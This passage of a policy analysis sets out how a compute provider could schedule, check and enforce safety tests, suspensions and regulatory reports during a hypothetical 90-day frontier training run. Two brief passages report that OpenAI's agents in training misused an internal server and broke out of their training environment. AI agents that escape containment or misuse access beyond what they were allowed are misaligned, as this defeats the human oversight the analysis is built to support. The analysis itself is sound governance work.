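A provider can repeat a check on a fixed date, after a set amount of computation, or when something changes. Most existing and proposed rules use fixed dates. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, large developers will have to renew their registration every two years, update their safety frameworks every year, and every three months summarize the risks from their internal use of models. The FRONTIER Act would require an assessor's report at least every six months. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months.

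Many of these dates would fall outside a 90-day run. If a check is due every T days, where T is more than 90, and the run starts at a random point in that cycle, the chance that no check falls during the run is 1 − 90/T.

| Check | Longest interval | Status in December 2026 | Chance that none falls due during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York registration renewal | 2 years | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 88% |
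| New York framework update | 1 year | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 75% |
| FRONTIER Act assessor's report | 6 months | Proposed | 51% |
| Anthropic's risk report | 6 months | Voluntary | 51% |
| New York summary of internal-use risks | 3 months | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | About 1% |

The three-month summary would almost always fall due during the run, but it goes to a state office, not the provider. It also covers models the company is using, so it might leave out one that is still in training. Fixed dates work better for documents that expire, because a provider can check a certificate's expiry date before the run and require a replacement two weeks before the certificate expires.

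Checks scheduled by computation follow the model's progress more closely than checks scheduled by date. If the developer doubled the number of chips, N-4 would be two-thirds complete on day 30 instead of one-third, and a test planned for that day would come too late. If repairs stopped the cluster for a week, the developer could end up testing a model that had barely changed. The provider can also estimate computation from its own records, so the developer cannot delay a test by reporting slow progress.

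Some changes have nothing to do with how far training has advanced. A contract could require the developer to report at least four kinds of event:

- **A security incident.** New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, while California allows 15 days, or a sixth of the example run. New York's definition covers theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that lost a saved copy of N-4 might have nothing to report. The contract should cover any unauthorized access to the weights and require notice to the provider within 24 hours.
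- **New owners.** From January 1, 2027, a change of ownership will require a new filing in New York. The provider would also need to repeat its own identity and export-control checks.
- **A changed safety framework.** The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 30 days to publish its reasons for an important change, by which time a third of the run could have passed. The provider should ask for the new text before it takes effect.
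- **A run that outgrows its declaration.** Suppose the developer forecast at most 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the planned pace, N-4 would pass that on about day 117. The provider could ask for a new declaration as soon as the developer booked the cluster beyond that date.

The provider can detect the last of these itself, but it relies on the developer to report the others, and the developer may not know about them. AI agents that OpenAI was training began misusing an internal server in May 2026, and the company did not find the problem until July 4. A provider therefore needs scheduled checks even if the developer reports every event it knows about.

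### What developers promise about testing during training

Anthropic times its risk reports by the calendar and by when a model goes into use. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A model still in training that nobody inside the company is using does not trigger either promise.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy did tie tests to computation. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, refers to tests after a fourfold increase in computation or after three months, and says the policy left unclear whether the three-month limit applied during training. Neither trigger would have worked well for N-4. If its predecessor had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a fourfold increase would be 1.2 × 10^26, more than the whole planned run. The three-month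 limit, counted from the first day of training, would be reached just after training ended.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes risk management on "various checkpoints" of a model but sets no fixed interval for it. Google fully assesses a new model for dangerous abilities before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it checks after each round of post-training (training that follows the main run) whether abilities have increased enough to need another full assessment. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the danger level, so that a model should trigger a warning before reaching it.

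A provider would probably want the developer to stop training if a test showed that N-4 had passed a danger threshold. Neither Google nor Anthropic makes a general promise to do this. Google's framework allows continued training of a model that could help with a cyberattack if its weights are secure enough, because it requires safeguards against misuse only for release. Anthropic commits to delaying development when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The provider would therefore have to negotiate a promise to stop training N-4 within 24 hours, because the developer's framework would not already include one.

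### How long a test takes

Frequent testing can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the policy that in 2024 it finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the results, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations had still left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step.

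The time needed depends on the kind of test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that automated question sets run fairly quickly but give limited insight. Tests in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities take longer, as do studies that measure how much a model helps volunteers with a task. The report also warns that a question set may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, because the model has not yet learned to follow instructions.

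A developer has two ways around this problem. It can measure how well the unfinished model predicts scientific text, which requires no fine-tuning and gives an early sign of what the model knows. It can also briefly fine-tune a copy of the model and test that. The second method is more informative but takes more work, and brief fine-tuning may not bring out everything the finished model will be able to do.

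Neither method requires the main run to stop. Testing a copy on 500 other chips for a week would cost about $168,000 at $2 per chip-hour, while holding all 32,000 chips idle for that week would cost $10.5 million. If the run continues, however, N-4 would complete another 8% of its training before the results arrived. It would complete almost a third during a four-week study with volunteers, so the results would describe a much earlier version of the model.

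### A schedule for the 90-day run

The schedule below combines quick tests at set amounts of computation with an early security inspection. It allows seven days for each set of test results. The days shown are based on a steady training pace, and the checks would fall on different days if the pace changed.

| Computation used | Day | Developer supplies | Outside assessor supplies | Provider does |
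|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Signed declaration of dates, computation and planned tests | Certificate covering the facts in the declaration | Saves dated copies and releases the chips |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9 | Network settings and a list of people with access to the weights | Inspection of security at the site | Compares usage with the declaration |
| 3.3 × 10^25 | 30 | Results from a saved copy by day 37 | Confirmation that the tests took place, with a few repeated | Confirms the total computation |
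| 6.7 × 10^25 | 60 | Results from a second copy by day 67, and a new forecast of the final total | The same | Confirms the total and looks for expired documents |
| 9 × 10^25 | 81 | Results from a third copy by day 88 | A statement of whether N-4 has passed any danger threshold | Decides whether any open problem should delay the finish |
| 10^26 | 90 | Results for the finished model before anyone uses it internally | A comparison of the results with the developer's forecasts | Records the final total |

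The check at 10^25 FLOP examines the network and access controls on the real cluster while the saved copies are still worth little to a thief. It comes too early to show much about N-4's abilities. The test on day 30 comes soon after N-4 passes the 3 × 10^25 FLOP that its predecessor used. From about then on, the old model's results are no longer a good guide to what the new one can do.

The provider's estimate of computation does not need to be exact, because an error of 10% would move the day-30 test by about three days. The developer and provider should agree on the formula beforehand so that they do not argue about when the test is due.

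Computation is a poor guide to when to repeat the checks if the developer changes its training method, because reinforcement learning and other techniques used late in training can improve a model a great deal with few additional FLOP. If the developer plans to start reinforcement learning on day 75, for example, it should test a copy of the model just before and another a few days later. If it continues training N-4 at another site after day 90, it should continue the scheduled checks there too.

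This timetable depends on an assessor being available on the right days. A shortage of assessors could delay the run through no fault of the developer. In that case, the provider could accept the developer's own results for the day-30 test, as long as an assessor checks them before day 60.

### Responses to a missed or failed check

A missed check may mean only that someone forgot to send a file. Building on the escalating responses that Heim and colleagues describe, a contract could set out these steps:

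1. **Query.** The provider asks what happened and sets a deadline for an answer, perhaps two days. Training continues.
2. **Time to correct.** The developer gets a fixed period to fix the problem, such as seven days for missing test results or 30 days for a late certificate. It sends the provider a dated plan.
3. **No new capacity.** The provider keeps the present cluster running but delivers no more chips and accepts no extension. This costs the developer little during the current run but could delay its next one.
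4. **Suspension.** The provider stops the training run and preserves the saved copies. The developer keeps enough chips to test them.
5. **Report to a regulator.** The provider sends the evidence to a public authority with power to investigate, such as a state attorney general.

Some failures are too serious for the provider to begin with a query. If an intruder were copying N-4's weights, the provider should cut the connection immediately and tell the authorities the same day. If a test showed that N-4 had passed a danger threshold and the developer had promised to stop within 24 hours, the provider should suspend the run when that time ran out. The provider can also report a failure before suspending a run. A false statement about a test last year may justify a report, but stopping the chips would not correct it.

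Suspending a run is technically simple if the provider is willing to stop a whole cluster. Heim and colleagues consider cutting off an account highly feasible, because providers already control access to their hardware. They find that a provider cannot currently block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. For N-4, the provider could disconnect most of the servers from one another and leave a few hundred chips linked. The developer could still run tests on those chips but not continue training at a useful speed.

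The contract also has to allow the provider to share evidence with a regulator. Otherwise, the confidentiality clause that protects the developer's business might prevent the provider from reporting a serious problem.

### The cost of a pause

After a pause, the developer can resume training from the latest saved copy. If it saves a copy every two hours, an unexpected stop wastes at most two hours of training, or about $125,000 in rent. A planned stop wastes almost nothing, since the developer can save a copy first. Restarting a cluster of this size may take some additional hours.

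The larger expense is rent, which continues while the chips sit idle. A seven-day suspension would cost $10.5 million, about 8% of the price of the run. The developer could reduce this by using the chips to serve customers, if the reason for the suspension allowed it. The delay might cost more than the rent if a competitor released a better model first.

The contract needs to specify who pays for a suspension. If the developer caused the failure, it should keep paying rent while the run is suspended. If a review finds that the provider had no good reason to suspend the run, the provider should refund the rent for that period and extend the contract by the length of the suspension. These terms encourage the developer to fix problems quickly and discourage the provider from suspending runs without good reason.

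### Stopping a run when the evidence is incomplete

A provider will often have to decide before it knows whether anything is wrong. Stopping a safe run wastes money and may help a competitor, which could be the provider itself. Letting a dangerous one continue could harm people who have no connection with either company. A simple rule is to pause when:

probability that the pause prevents a loss × size of the loss > cost of the pause

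The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The table shows the lowest probability of preventing a loss of that size that would make a pause worth the rent.

| Length of pause | Rent for idle chips | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $3 million | 0.3% |
| 7 days | $10.5 million | 1.1% |
| 14 days | $21 million | 2.1% |
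| 45 days | $67.5 million | 6.8% |

These figures support short pauses for serious warnings. A provider that thought a pause had a 1% chance of preventing such a loss could justify stopping for two days to get an answer, but not for two weeks. The calculation leaves out the developer's other losses from delay, which would raise the probability needed to justify a pause, and any deaths, which would lower it.

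The rule depends on what the pause would prevent, not on how alarming the failure sounds. A late certificate by itself hardly changes the chance of a disaster that week. Pausing would not recover stolen weights, but it would prevent the theft of later, more capable versions. If agents were breaking out of the training environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, stopping the chips might prevent harm directly. In other cases, most of the danger would come after training, when people start to use the model, so the provider has time to ask questions while the run continues.

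That time runs out as the model nears completion. On day 30, a developer that lost the cluster would still need about 64,000 chips for a month to finish N-4. On day 81, it would need only about 9,600, which would be far easier to find elsewhere. The developer would also have a saved copy with most of the finished model's abilities by then. A provider with doubts on day 30 should therefore try to settle them before the test on day 60.

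To limit mistakes, the contract could list the failures that justify suspension and have an outside expert review each one within five days. The developer should see the evidence and be able to reply. In an emergency, the provider could stop the run first, but the same review would follow. Five days of idle chips would cost $7.5 million, so it would help if the two companies chose the expert before training starts.

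### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill text published by Trahan's office sets out a two-stage process.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would first get notice, an opportunity to correct the problem and a chance to be heard. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and would last 90 days. The Secretary could then renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

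Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on day 40 of N-4's training. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. If it asked on day 45, the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide by day 75, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the decision came on day 75 and no final order followed, the provisional order would lapse a week later. If a final order came on day 75, it would last until day 165.

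The two orders together could stop a run for 135 days before any renewal. At $1.5 million a day, the idle chips would cost about $203 million, more than the $139 million price of the entire run. The developer could apply to have either order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final order followed.

This procedure is slower and more formal than a provider's would need to be, but it would apply to much more serious cases. A late test or an expired certificate would not by itself amount to an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also apply to N-4 at any provider, so the developer could not escape it by moving a saved copy elsewhere. It would normally cover modified versions of N-4 and new models trained largely on its outputs as well.

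The bill would bind anyone who knew of an order and acted together with the developer in the work the order prohibited. This section does not mention compute providers, but a court might well apply it to a provider that knowingly kept the chips running. The penalty could reach $10 million a day, more than six times the daily rent.

The provider might not know about the order at first, because the bill requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones. So the contract should require the developer to tell the provider about any order the day it arrives. The developer might also argue, as it could over registration in New York, that N-4 is not a frontier model until it passes 10^26 operations at the end of its planned run. Congress could remove this doubt by covering models that a developer intends to train beyond the threshold.

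The Office of Rep. Trahan describes emergency orders as the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit applies to federal officials, so a provider could still suspend a run under its own contract.

### Making the threat to suspend believable

A developer will take the threat of suspension seriously only if it expects the provider to carry it out. A provider that gets a third of its revenue from one developer has a reason to accept that developer's excuses.

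Several contract terms would make it harder for the provider to accept excuses. The contract could require the run to be suspended automatically when the assessor reports that test results are more than ten days late, unless a named official at the provider, who should not be responsible for sales, signs a decision to continue. The provider would have to send each of these decisions to the assessor, so that it could not quietly overlook a failure. It would also help if the customer had to keep paying rent during a justified suspension, because enforcing the rule would then not immediately cost the provider money.

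The early steps have to be believable too. A provider that ignores a missed deadline on day 37 will have trouble convincing the developer that it would stop the run on day 67. It could start with a small step, such as refusing an extension or holding back the next delivery of chips. The two companies could also rehearse a suspension in the first week by saving a copy, stopping the cluster for an hour and restarting it. This would cost about $60,000 in rent and would show that they could stop the run without losing work.

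The developer could still threaten to take its next contract elsewhere. That threat would be weaker if other providers used the same conditions, and weaker still if a law required every provider to suspend service in the same circumstances. A company that trains models on its own chips has no separate provider to suspend its service, so a believable threat of suspension would have to come from a regulator.
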